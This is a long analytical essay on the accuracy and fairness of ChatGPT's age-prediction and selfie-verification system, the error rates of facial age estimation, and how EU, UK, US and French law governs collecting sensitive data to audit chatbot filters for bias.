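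1. New users state their age. Anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 goes straight into a restricted version, which OpenAI relaunched in August 2026 with *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*.
2. A model estimates whether each remaining account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four kinds of signal: the age of the account, the times of day when it is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, now also mentions the general topics a user talks about.
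3. If the model isn't confident or lacks information, the account gets the teen version. An adult date of birth doesn't prevent this, and a later estimate can move an account that has had the adult version for years.
4. The teen version limits graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role-play, and content that promotes extreme dieting or beauty standards. It also carries no advertisements.
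5. An adult can get out by proving their age to Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It passes on a date of birth or an estimated age, and OpenAI then stops running age prediction on that account.

In January, OpenAI promised that wrongly restricted users would "always" have a quick way to restore full access. On its help page, however, OpenAI guarantees this option only to adults whom a new age estimate has moved out of the adult version, and tells everyone else to check whether their account offers it.

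The signals in step 2 are all proxies for age, and some adults will show the ones typical of teenagers. A nurse may chat at odd hours after a night shift, and a teacher or a mature student may ask about homework all day. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* suggests that new accounts, late-night use and teenage topics can all put an adult in the teen version. That's plausible, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how much each signal counts, so outsiders can't tell which of these people the model misjudges.

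### What anyone knows about the error rates

As of December 2026, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an error rate for this system, overall or for any group. In August, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, complained to Engadget that both rates were missing (*Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*). On its help page, OpenAI says only that age prediction "is not perfect".

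The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's age-check system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be 12 million young people. The report gives no breakdown by sex, ethnicity or language, and the system may have changed since.

It also leaves out the opposite error, mistaking adults for minors, which could affect more people. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026, of whom about 900 million may be adults. Each percentage point of adults misclassified would then be nine million people. If the rate were 5%, a number invented here for illustration, 45 million adults would be in the teen version alongside 88 million correctly identified minors, making about one in three people there an adult.

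The best outside test checked whether the system missed minors. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers registered several accounts with an age of 19 and then wrote as young adolescents. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They also said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies but moved none of the accounts to the teen version.

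This shows that the system can miss very strong evidence. It doesn't give an error rate, because the test was of accounts, not individual prompts, and there were only a few accounts, all in the San Francisco Bay Area. A week may also be too short for a system that looks at habits over time, though the system doesn't need to infer age from habits when a user says "I'm 13".

### Estimating age from a face

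An adult whom the first check mistakes for a minor may have to take a selfie, and software that estimates age from faces has its own disparities. NIST, the US standards institute, tests such software on photos of people whose ages it knows. When it resumed this testing in 2024, with about 11.5 million photos, accuracy varied with sex, region of birth, age and image quality, according to ID Tech Wire's *No Clear Winner in NIST Age Estimation Assessment*.

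NIST's terms run the opposite way to those for a filter. Its false positive is a minor who passes as an adult, and its false negative is an adult whom the software takes for a minor. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports these results from May 2026:

- An algorithm from Entrust took 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men for minors. The article doesn't give the cut-off behind these rates.
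- An algorithm from Dermalog had the lowest rate of passing minors when people had to look at least 25, at 1.7%, give or take one percentage point.
- Innovatrics brought its average error for East African men and women below 3.5 years, the level at which NIST marks a result in yellow. Cognitec also reduced its error for East African women.

The gap between men and women is large for such a good algorithm. Entrust's algorithm wrongly rejected the smallest share of women that NIST had recorded, and the second-smallest share of men.

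The East African results are harder to interpret because an average error doesn't show whether the software guesses too old or too young. Software that guesses everyone three years too old has the same average error as software that guesses everyone three years too young, but the first lets minors through and the second blocks adults. An auditor therefore needs each group's two error rates separately. The report card that NIST (2026) published for Innovatrics plots them for six regions of birth: East Africa, West Africa, Eastern Europe, East Asia, South East Asia and South Asia. It also summarizes the differences between regions with a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. A low value means that accuracy is similar across regions, but it doesn't identify the region with the worst accuracy.

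NIST doesn't break down its results by skin tone. It treats region of birth as a sign of ethnicity, which is a rough substitute because skin tone varies widely within regions such as South Asia, and its six regions leave out people born in the Americas. Its main photographs are official ones, from visa applications, arrests, immigration interviews and border crossings. The report card includes selfies, but they are all of one man, the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself nearly every day since 2000. Somebody using a cheap phone in a dark bedroom might get worse results. Biometric Update doesn't discuss Persona's results, so ChatGPT users may face higher or lower error rates than these.

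Because the software is often off by a few years, a service may require people to look at least as old as a "challenge age" set well above 18. If the challenge age is 25, a 20-year-old whom the software correctly judges to be 20 will fail and need another way to prove their age. Raising the challenge age keeps out more minors, but it also makes more adults prove their age another way, and almost all of them are young.

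### How errors compound over two checks

For an adult to get stuck in the teen version, both checks have to go wrong:

share of adults stuck = share whom the model takes for minors × share of those whom the selfie check rejects

This invented example has two groups. The selfie check's error rates are close to Entrust's for women and men, and everyone the model misclassifies takes a selfie.

| | Group A | Group B |
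|---|---|---|
| Adults | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| The model takes for minors | 5,000 (5%) | 10,000 (10%) |
| The selfie check then rejects | 300 (6%) | 1,300 (13%) |
| Share of all adults stuck | 0.3% | 1.3% |

At each check, group B's error rate is about twice group A's. These ratios multiply, so after both checks group B's members are more than four times as likely to be stuck. Yet the difference in percentage points shrinks, from five after the first check to one after the second. The selfie check therefore closes most of the gap in percentage points but doubles the ratio, and a provider or a critic could truthfully report only one of these results. An audit should give both, along with the number of people affected.

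Some people never take the selfie because they have no camera, distrust the request or don't notice that their account has changed. The example leaves them out, so it understates the harm. Suppose 80% of the affected adults in group A try, but only 50% in group B. Then 1,240 people in group A stay stuck, including 1,000 who never tried, and 5,650 people in group B stay stuck, including 5,000 who never tried. Most of the harm falls on people who drop out between the checks, and testing the face software would reveal none of it.

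The two checks may also make mistakes about the same people. An 18-year-old is more likely than a 40-year-old to write like a teenager and to look like one. If most of the adults the model gets wrong are that young, the selfie check might reject 30% of those in group B instead of 13%, which would leave 3,000 people stuck instead of 1,300 if everyone tried it. The calculation therefore needs the selfie check's error rate among the people who reach it, which a laboratory average doesn't measure.

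For minors, the second check adds errors, because it gives them another chance to pass as adults. Suppose the model mistakes 120 of 1,000 minors for adults. If half of the other 880 try a selfie and the software passes 5% of those 440, another 22 are missed, and the share missed rises from 12% to 14.2%. Since OpenAI stops predicting the age of anyone who has verified it, those 22 would probably keep the adult version even if their later conversations seemed childish.

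### What Ofcom asks services to show

In the UK, the standard for age checks includes fairness between groups. The Online Safety Act requires services that allow pornography to use "highly effective" checks, and Ofcom, the regulator, expects the same of the riskiest services where users share content. Whether the duty applies to a chatbot depends on what the chatbot offers.

Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024) sets four criteria. A check must be technically accurate in laboratory tests, robust in real use, reliable in giving reproducible results from trustworthy evidence, and fair, which means that it "avoids or minimises bias and discriminatory outcomes". If a method uses AI, the service needs two kinds of evidence of fairness:

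- The developers trained and tested it on data that reflects the diversity of the people who will use it.
- Someone evaluated it for "outcome / error parity" and found no significant bias.

Ofcom also wants checks to be easy for everyone to use. Its *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* tells services that publish their own pornography to keep an up-to-date written record and to consider offering alternatives when a method works well for only some users.

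The phrase "outcome / error parity" covers two tests that can give different results, just as block rates and error rates can for a filter. Error parity is the better test here, because even a perfect age check would restrict more people in a group with more minors. Ofcom's summary doesn't specify how large a difference counts as significant or which groups a service has to compare.

The whole process has to meet the four criteria, including fairness, but a service only has to run the parity evaluation on each method. In the example above, a provider could evaluate the model and the selfie check separately, find that each was about twice as likely to fail group B, and never calculate that group B's members were four times as likely to get stuck.

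Ofcom accepts facial age estimation and matching a face to a photo ID as methods that can be highly effective, and rejects simply asking users their age. Its list of examples doesn't include estimating age from users' behaviour, as OpenAI does, though the list isn't exhaustive. Ofcom's July 2026 report to Parliament on age checks sampled 32 pornography, dating and social media services, according to Miah and Littlewood's *Online Safety* (2026), so it wasn't a study of chatbots. But Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026) reports that Ofcom expressed "serious doubts" about some models that infer age and warned that they may miss significant numbers of children. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into one platform's checks at the same time.

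### Missed minors and restricted adults

Child-safety groups worry most about the minors these systems miss. A 14-year-old with an adult account can see advertisements and gets none of the extra limits on role-play or dieting content. Common Sense Media adds that ChatGPT may falsely reassure parents by talking to their child as a 13-year-old while the account still has adult settings. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a group that campaigns for a safer internet for children, told Engadget that the teen version has no mechanism for accountability. Missing a minor could do more harm if OpenAI released the erotic chat feature it postponed in March 2026.

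Some adults, meanwhile, have to hand over a selfie or an identity document to get back a service they already had, and in some cases had already paid for. TechRadar quotes a Reddit user who called the system a "Great way to force people to upload selfies", and another who would rather delete the account. These anecdotes don't show how common the problem is, but the burden is clearly uneven. Someone whose selfie fails can use a passport or driving licence instead, but only if they have one. In Italy, where Persona may ask for both a selfie and an ID, a person without documents might have no way to regain access.

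OpenAI has said that it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict. That's a defensible reason to wrongly restrict more adults in order to miss fewer minors, since most adults can do without violent role-play for a day. It doesn't justify letting those mistakes fall mainly on night workers or people without passports. The safer default also doesn't seem to have helped in Common Sense Media's test. If the system doesn't treat an account as uncertain when its user claims to be 13, the default protects fewer minors than it appears to.

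Some changes would help either minors or adults without doing much harm to the other group. The system could ask for proof of age when a user plainly says they are under 18. This would identify some minors without flagging adults because of their sleeping habits, though it would occasionally flag a novelist writing in a child's voice. More ways to prove age would help adults who lack a passport or a camera. Ofcom's list includes credit card checks, mobile network records and email-based estimates, each of which excludes different people.

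Privacy protection can make unfairness harder to find. Persona deletes selfies and IDs within seven days, and OpenAI never receives them. That's good for users, but an auditor who later wanted to know whether the selfie check rejected adults with dark skin more often would have no pictures to examine. Someone would have to record each result by group before the deletion, which would mean collecting another sensitive fact about people who may already resent having sent a selfie.

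## What the law says about collecting sensitive data for audits

An auditor comparing groups of real users needs some record of who belongs to which group. EU law forbids most records of people's ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation, but since July 2026 it has made an exception for companies that look for bias in their own AI systems. American law restricts such records much less, but also gives the provider of a general chatbot little reason to look for bias.

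### The GDPR's ban and its exceptions

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans the processing of special category data. This category covers data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Processing means almost anything a company can do with data, including collecting, combining and deleting it.

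The GDPR's list of sensitive data doesn't include sex, age, language, education or income. A provider can therefore compare a filter's error rates for men and women, or for messages in Polish and English, under the regulation's ordinary rules. Those rules still require a legal ground, such as consent or a legitimate interest, and limit the data to what the purpose needs.

To compare people by ethnicity, religion, disability or sexual orientation, the provider also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9. One is explicit consent, which users can give, for example, when they answer a voluntary survey. EU or national law can also allow processing for research and statistics, which helps universities more than companies, or for reasons of substantial public interest, if the law is proportionate and includes safeguards. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) interprets the exceptions strictly,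 so a company can't just declare that its audit is in the public interest.

Asking users for consent is the simplest legal way to collect sensitive data, but the data then comes only from the people who answer, and these may not include the users whom the safety filter blocks most often.

The GDPR protects identifiable people, so an auditor needs no exception to send matched prompts from invented users named Emily and Fatima. Publishing a false positive rate for a large group doesn't require an exception either, as long as nobody can work out an individual's data from it.

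Breaking the rules can be expensive. According to the EDPB's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing*, Norway, which applies the GDPR without being in the EU, fined an advertising company €8.6 million in October 2026 in a decision that cites Article 9. (The EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, brings together the national data protection authorities.)

### When a guess counts as sensitive data

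CJEU case law makes it hard for a company that estimates users' ethnicity from their surnames and addresses to argue that it holds no special category data, even though names and addresses alone don't count as such.

The CJEU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), case C-184/20, concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission then published much of this online, including details about each person's spouse or partner. A partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers can often deduce a person's sexual orientation from it. The court held that publishing data that can indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation counts as processing special category data. It rejected a distinction between data "revealing" some attributes and data "concerning" others, both of which Article 9 covers, although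 "concerning" might seem to require a more direct link.

In 2023 the court applied the same reasoning to Meta, which linked users' visits to other websites and apps to their accounts. *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, a page from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, quotes the ruling that this counts as processing special category data if it allows sensitive information to be revealed. SCL's *CJEU rules that a national competition authority can find* notes that this applies whether the information is about the user or someone else. The court also held that it doesn't matter whether the information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it.

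In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the CJEU treated customers' medicine orders placed with a pharmacy through Amazon as health data, even when the medicines were sold without a prescription. The court didn't require certainty that the medicine was for the buyer rather than, say, a relative.

In the CJEU's more recent *Case C-474/24* (2026), four athletes objected to Austrian bodies publishing their names and doping bans online. The court held in July that a doping ban isn't normally health data, and that naming the banned substance generally doesn't make it so. It does become health data if the substance, combined with other information, reveals something about the athlete's health, as could happen if someone took it for a specific medical condition without applying for permission.

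None of these cases involved a fairness audit, but they suggest how a court would treat one. A surname that a provider keeps for billing probably isn't special category data, since it reveals little by itself, much like the name of the banned substance. A table that gives an account a 60% probability of belonging to a Black user almost certainly is, because its whole purpose is to reveal ethnicity, and the estimate doesn't have to be certain or even right to count.

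Whether a dialect label is sensitive data depends on the dialect and on whether the label can be linked to a person. If an auditor removes everything that could identify the writer and then labels a message as African American English, the label doesn't reveal anything about an identifiable person. The same label on a named account probably reveals the person's ethnic origin. A label for Bavarian probably wouldn't, since it mostly suggests where someone grew up.

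Chat logs need careful handling even before anyone adds labels, because they can contain sensitive data about users and other people. A CV that mentions volunteering at a mosque may reveal its owner's religion, and the user who pasted it in may be someone else, such as her career adviser. Removing account names doesn't make a log anonymous if the text still identifies someone.

Guessing users' ethnicity is legally no easier for a provider in the EU than asking for it. It may be harder, because users can consent when they answer a question, but they usually haven't consented to a program guessing their ethnicity.

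### Article 4a, condition by condition

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, at first allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process special category data to find and correct bias. High-risk systems include those that employers use to select job applicants. A general chatbot and its filter aren't normally high-risk, however many people use them.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), in force since 27 July, replaced that rule with a new Article 4a. The article's second paragraph extends the permission to providers of other AI systems and models, and to deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their work). In the Azure example, Microsoft provides the filter, and the company that builds it into a chatbot may be a deployer.

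Suppose a provider suspects that its prompt filter over-blocks Muslim users and wants to compare error rates by religion. It must first show that the suspected bias is likely to affect people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. This case probably qualifies, since the filter would be limiting people's freedom of expression because of their religion. The argument is even stronger for ethnicity, because an EU directive from 2000 bans ethnic discrimination in services offered to the public. The article gives special weight to biases whose results feed back into a system, as would happen if the provider trained its next filter on messages that the current one had blocked.

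The processing must also be strictly necessary and meet six conditions.

**(a) Other data aren't enough.** The provider has to show that it can't effectively find and correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. So it should start with labelled texts and matched prompts, such as pairs of CVs that differ only in whether they mention a mosque or a church. If these tests reveal the bias and the provider can fix it, the provider may have no case for using data about anyone's religion. If the tests find no bias but Muslim users keep complaining, the provider can argue that matched prompts miss differences in what people write about. For dialect, it could point out that error rates for machine-written Chicano English may not hold for real speakers. Article 4a doesn't specify how much testing is enough.

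**(b) Limits on re-use, and strong security.** The provider must use technical measures to restrict re-use of the data, and must protect it with state-of-the-art methods, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. LinkedIn's method of matching scrambled member IDs and calculating with encrypted results would meet much of this condition. A provider that later used the answers about religion to choose advertisements would break it.

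**(c) Controlled access.** Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality may see the data, and the provider has to document their access. The reviewers who decide whether a blocked message was harmless don't need to know the user's religion, so the provider can keep their decisions separate from the records of religion until the final calculation.

**(d) No access by other parties.** The provider may not transmit or transfer the data to other parties or otherwise let them access it.

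**(e) Deletion.** The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. It should therefore test the corrected filter on new messages before it treats the bias as corrected, because it will then have to delete the group labels the test needs. It can keep totals for large groups, but it may have to ask users for their data again when it replaces the filter.

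**(f) Written justification.** The provider must explain in its records why it strictly needed special category data and why other data would not have been enough. Results from the synthetic tests in condition (a) would be the obvious evidence.

These conditions apply in addition to the GDPR, so the provider still has to tell users what it is doing and collect no more data than it needs. Before a large audit, it would usually also have to assess the privacy risks in writing.

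Paragraph 2 of Article 4a ends by stating that it creates no obligation to look for bias. A provider can therefore choose not to check how its filter treats Muslim users without breaking the article, though the largest services may have separate audit duties under the Digital Services Act.

The same regulation puts much more pressure on providers to add safety systems than to check whether those systems are fair. It prohibits AI systems that can foreseeably produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, unless they have reasonable safeguards. Its preamble lists refusal training, prompt guardrails and content filters as examples. The preamble describes intimate parts as including genitals, buttocks and breasts but not hair, so editing a picture to remove a woman's hijab would fall outside the prohibition, as it seems to under ChatGPT's rules.

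### What outside auditors can do

Condition (d) is the biggest obstacle to independent audits. A provider that relies on Article 4a can't give a university or a newspaper a table of users' religions and blocked messages, however carefully the recipient would protect it. The condition also hinders audits when Microsoft has the filter's results and another company has the information about users.

Meta's survey design is hard to fit into Article 4a too, because the outside survey company sees people's real answers. It's less clear whether an institution that holds only a meaningless fragment of each answer has "access" to the answers. It's also unclear whether contractors count as "other parties" under Article 4a, which doesn't define the term. The GDPR distinguishes a contractor who handles data on a company's instructions from a third party.

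An outside auditor could write the analysis program and have the provider run it, so that only group totals leave the company. The auditor would then have to trust the provider's logs and group labels, but could check some of these by mixing in test accounts with known results.

Auditors can also avoid relying on Article 4a by recruiting volunteers who explicitly consent to share their chats and state their group. Data collected with consent isn't subject to the ban on access by other parties, so a properly worded consent form could let several research teams use it. But the researchers would have to remove details about other people the volunteers mention, or have another legal ground for processing those details.

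### What critics wanted changed

The European Commission's draft of Article 4a was looser than the final version. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) supported the extension in principle. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, accepted that undetected bias can do more widespread harm than the processing needed to find it, and that no list of high-risk systems will ever be complete, but they wanted a narrower permission.

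They got much of what they asked for. The draft required processing to be only "necessary" for high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for other systems, while the final text requires strict necessity for both. As they asked, paragraph 2 now limits the permission to biases that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They also wanted the harm to be "sufficiently serious", but the final text requires only that it be likely.

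The authorities also objected that the draft didn't make clear whether companies had a duty to look for bias or only permission. Lawmakers settled this by ruling out a duty. Asked for examples, they added one to the preamble, about tools that assess applications for public permits and licences. It gives chatbot providers little guidance on when a filter's mistakes would justify asking people their religion.

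*The AI Omnibus* (2026) is more hostile, urging the European Parliament to reject the whole regulation. European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other organisations, including Amnesty International, published it in June, after negotiators had agreed the regulation's text. They argue that Article 4a will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. They also warn that advanced AI tools can easily re-identify people from pseudonymised data, and that regulators will struggle to detect misuse in systems that aren't high-risk, because most of the AI Act's requirements don't apply to those systems.

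Parliament and the Council adopted the regulation in July and kept pseudonymisation among the safeguards. EDRi's concern about pseudonymisation applies especially to chatbots, because replacing a name with a code does little to hide who someone is if the conversation mentions their employer, street and rare illness. A provider can reduce this risk by linking people's religion to counts of their messages, as in the survey design described earlier, rather than to whole conversations.

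The concern about oversight is also fair. The GDPR still applies and data protection authorities can demand a provider's records, but Article 4a doesn't require the provider to notify anyone before it starts using sensitive data. The worry that this will become routine is harder to assess so soon after the article took effect. The conditions are demanding enough that many companies may prefer not to audit, which would protect people's data but leave any unfair filters in place.

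The GDPR may change next. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that member states had agreed a position on simplifying it. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. They still have to negotiate with Parliament, and EDRi fears that the final law will add further exceptions for sensitive data in AI development, including where removing the data from a dataset would be disproportionately difficult.

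### The United States

The US has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so a chatbot provider can usually ask users about their ethnicity. Lenders are the main exception, but even they may ask as part of a "self-test", a voluntary check of whether they are complying with the law. If a self-test shows a likely violation and the lender corrects it, regulators and people suing the lender can't obtain the results. Chatbot providers have no equivalent protection, so a provider's lawyers may worry that a careful audit will be used as evidence against the company.

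About 20 states have general privacy laws. Many of these, including Virginia's and Colorado's, require a company to get consent before processing data that reveals ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation. Colorado's rules explicitly cover inferences about these traits. California instead gives people a right to limit how companies use such data. Several of the laws exempt internal research to improve or repair a product, and this exemption might cover an audit of a filter.

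A disparity in a general chatbot's filter is much less likely to be illegal. Federal law prohibits discrimination in particular areas, such as jobs, housing and lending. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 also covers hotels, restaurants and places of entertainment, but courts have generally not extended that part to services that exist only online. Section 1981, an older statute, gives people of all races the same right to make contracts, which could include chatbot subscriptions, but the person suing has to prove intentional discrimination. California's Unruh Act covers online businesses and also generally requires proof of intent, except in some disability cases.

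A filter that over-blocks African American English because of skewed training data would rarely meet that standard. A provider that discovered the problem and ignored it would have a weaker defense, though knowing about an unequal effect isn't the same as intending it.

In some areas, the law also prohibits disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. If an employer used a chatbot to screen applicants and its filter rejected CVs that mentioned a mosque, the rejected applicants could bring a disparate impact claim without proving that anyone meant to exclude Muslims.

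The federal government has retreated from enforcing disparate-impact rules. An executive order of 23 April 2025 told agencies to give them low priority. The agency that enforces employment discrimination law then moved to close its pending disparate-impact complaints. In November the consumer finance regulator proposed removing disparate impact from its lending rules, and in December the Justice Department removed it from the rules for organisations it funds. Workers can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute.

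Some state and local rules continue to reward or require testing:

- Under California regulations in force since October 2025, courts can consider whether an employer tested an automated hiring system for bias, and how good the testing was.
- New York City requires an independent bias audit of certain automated hiring tools within the year before their use, with published results by sex and ethnicity.
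- Colorado's 2024 AI law requires care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, and exempts self-testing from its definition of discrimination. Lawmakers postponed it to June 2026.

These rules apply to decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, so they don't cover the filter on a general chatbot. In December 2025, another executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's by name. A provider should check each rule's current status before relying on it.

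Fixing a disparity can create a legal risk. A provider that used its ethnicity data to give Black users a higher cut-off than White users would be treating individuals differently because of race, the kind of intentional distinction that Section 1981 targets. Retraining the filter on more examples of African American English is much safer, because the new filter applies the same way to every user.

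### The United Kingdom and France

The UK kept the GDPR's ban on processing special category data when it left the EU, but its Data Protection Act 2018 has an exception for equality monitoring. An organisation may process data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation without consent if this is necessary to check whether different groups receive equal opportunity or treatment, in order to promote equality. The exception doesn't include political opinions, so it wouldn't cover a comparison of how often a chatbot refuses conservative and liberal users.

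The organisation can't use the data to make decisions about particular people, or process it if doing so is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. Anyone can give written notice that they want their data left out. The organisation also needs a written policy that explains how it complies and when it will delete the data. The rules do not ban sharing outright, so a British provider could bring in an outside auditor more easily than an EU provider relying on Article 4a.

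In the UK, inferences about people can also count as special category data. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, doesn't treat every list of surnames this way, but its guidance does when an organisation uses the names to infer ethnicity or religion. The monitoring exception could then cover the inference if the provider really needed to make it.

British providers have a stronger legal reason than American ones to check whether their filters treat groups differently. The Equality Act 2010 covers services offered to the public, including many online services, and prohibits indirect discrimination, the British equivalent of disparate impact. If a filter blocked far more harmless messages from one ethnic group, the provider might have to show that the filter was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as preventing abuse. This would be hard to show if a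 slightly different filter prevented just as much abuse with fewer mistakes.

France applies the GDPR and the AI Act but is much warier of ethnic categories. Article 1 of its constitution guarantees equality without distinction of origin, race or religion. In 2007 the Constitutional Council struck down a provision that would have made it easier to collect ethnic data for studies of diversity and discrimination. The Council said such studies can't be based on ethnic or racial origin, but can use objective facts such as a person's name, nationality or place of birth. Storing special category data without consent or another legal exception is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison and a €300,000 fine.

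French researchers therefore usually ask where people and their parents were born. The answers can show whether a filter over-blocks people with Algerian parents, but they don't identify people who still face discrimination after their families have lived in France for generations. This practice also leaves auditors without an official table of surnames by ethnicity. Article 4a applies in France as in the rest of the EU, but a provider that used it to sort French users into ethnic groups would risk a dispute over whether doing so is compatible with the 2007 decision.

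Matched prompts have a firmer legal basis. French criminal law has long accepted evidence from "testing", in which people apply for a job, a flat or a service to expose discrimination. Matched prompts use invented users instead of real applicants, but the method is similar and requires no ethnic records.

The table summarises the rules for individual records of users' ethnicity. Totals for large groups are generally easier to share.

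| Jurisdiction | Ask? | Infer? | Store? | Share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, with explicit consent, or under Article 4a if other data aren't enough | Only on the same conditions as asking | Yes, securely; under Article 4a, only until the bias is corrected or the retention period ends | Not under Article 4a; possible with explicit consent |
| France | Birthplace and nationality are safer questions than ethnicity | Very risky for ethnic categories | As in the EU, with criminal penalties for unlawful storage | As in the EU |
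| UK | Yes, for equality monitoring | Yes, if necessary for equality monitoring | Yes, with a written policy, unless the person objects | Yes, if necessary and secure |
| US (end of 2025) | Usually; lenders face special limits | Usually; some states require consent | Usually, subject to state law | Usually, subject to state law and the company's own privacy promises |

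## Whether people should be asked, or guessed about

Even where the law lets a provider record its users' ethnicity or religion, the provider still has to decide whether to do so. A leak of these records would often do the most harm to the people an audit would help most.

### The case for collecting

The argument for collecting group data has three premises:

1. Companies rarely correct a disparity that they haven't measured.
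2. The people it harms can't prove it themselves, especially if they have little money or influence.
3. A company that measures a disparity is more likely to correct it.

For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 people working on or near algorithmic fairness, mostly at technology companies. Nearly all the companies that gathered their own data knew people's age and gender, and they often used this information to test for bias. Few knew anyone's race, so most didn't test for racial bias. A product manager at a social media company said that colleagues asked "Where's race?" at every assessment.

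A user whose harmless message gets blocked can't tell how often the filter blocks other people. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) describes a cycle in which a company releases a system, individuals expose an outrageous failure, and the company patches it. That can work for outrageous failures, but nobody will notice from personal experience that their group's false positive rate is 4% instead of 2%.

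The third premise is the weakest. It held at one healthcare organisation, whose model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis for people who spoke English as a second language. Staff needed a record of patients' languages to trace part of the problem to a lack of information about sepsis in Spanish. But measurement doesn't always lead to correction. Other interviewees had shelved their findings because their company had no policy on the group in question.

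Auditors can also find disparities without new personal data, for example by using matched prompts. In *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, a guide from the US civil liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2024) argues that a lack of demographic data neither excuses inaction nor justifies careless collection. A company could, for example, check whether an app works worse for people who use its accessibility features, without presuming that they are disabled. Some methods look for the worst-treated users without group labels, but Wang and colleagues warn that these may group together unrelated mistakes instead of finding a disadvantaged community. The case for collecting personal data is therefore strongest for disparities that the less intrusive tests would miss.

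### Leaks and government demands

In 2025, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law was investigating antisemitism at the University of Pennsylvania and subpoenaed the university for the names and contact details of Jewish faculty and students. A judge ordered the university to comply. The agency dropped the subpoena in July 2026 (Wiessner, 2026, *US agency drops bid to force Penn to provide names in antisemitism*), and a faculty group later persuaded an appeals court to throw out the order (Unglesbee, 2026, *AAUP gets order over Jewish employee records at Penn ‘off the books’*).

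Chatbot companies get such demands too. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for the second half of 2024 lists 13 requests for the content of chats. The number rose to 75 in the second half of 2025 and 146 in the first half of 2026, probably in part because ChatGPT grew. In the US, OpenAI (2025) requires a warrant or equivalent before it releases chats, but a subpoena can be enough for other user data. A survey answer about religion is neither a prompt nor a reply, so a government might be able to get it more easily than chats.

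Even if many users' chats already reveal their religion, a government that wanted a list of Muslim users would have to search the chats for them, whereas a column headed "religion" would already identify them. A provider can't hand over what it never held, which is why Meta split its survey answers between outside institutions. Deleting the answers also helps, if it happens in time. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received seven preservation requests, which ask a company to keep data it might otherwise delete. This objection is therefore strong against a list held by the provider, but weaker against a survey whose answers no single organisation can read.

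### Use for other purposes

A company that sells advertising could also use a table of its users' ethnicity, made for a fairness audit, to target ads. Bogen notes that LinkedIn infers the age and gender of all its users, mainly for personalisation and advertising but also for fairness work.

Governments reuse data too. Andrus and Villeneuve describe how the US government used prisoners' demographic and criminal records in 2019 to develop a tool for estimating their risk of reoffending and planning suitable programmes. In March 2020, officials told the prison service to use the tool to help decide who could move to home confinement during the pandemic. Even some of the fairness specialists whom Andrus and colleagues interviewed doubted that their own companies would keep audit data from being used for other purposes.

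One of these interviewees, an outside adviser, suggested that auditors insist on a public, enforceable promise to use the data only for the audit. A company can also restrict access, as Airbnb does by letting only its anti-discrimination team see guests' perceived race. But Bogen points out that developers who can't see the data can't test their own models early, so they find problems late. Restricting access still seems worthwhile for a chatbot's filter, since the people who retrain it mostly need examples of wrongly blocked messages, not the religion of whoever wrote them.

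### Consent that isn't free

Someone who needs a chatbot for work may agree to anything it asks just to keep using it, and Andrus and Villeneuve argue that much online consent is this kind of resignation. Requiring an answer for access would be the plainest abuse, but people may also worry that their answer will change the service. When one social media company asked users whether they would share more about themselves to make search results more diverse, most said no, and some wondered what the company would stop showing them if they did. Chatbot users have good reason to worry about this too, since one word in a biography changed how often Gemma completed a task.

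A provider can answer much of this objection by making the question optional, keeping the answers away from the model and telling users so. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement for recruitment, in which a third party invites candidates to share their data only after the employer has decided.

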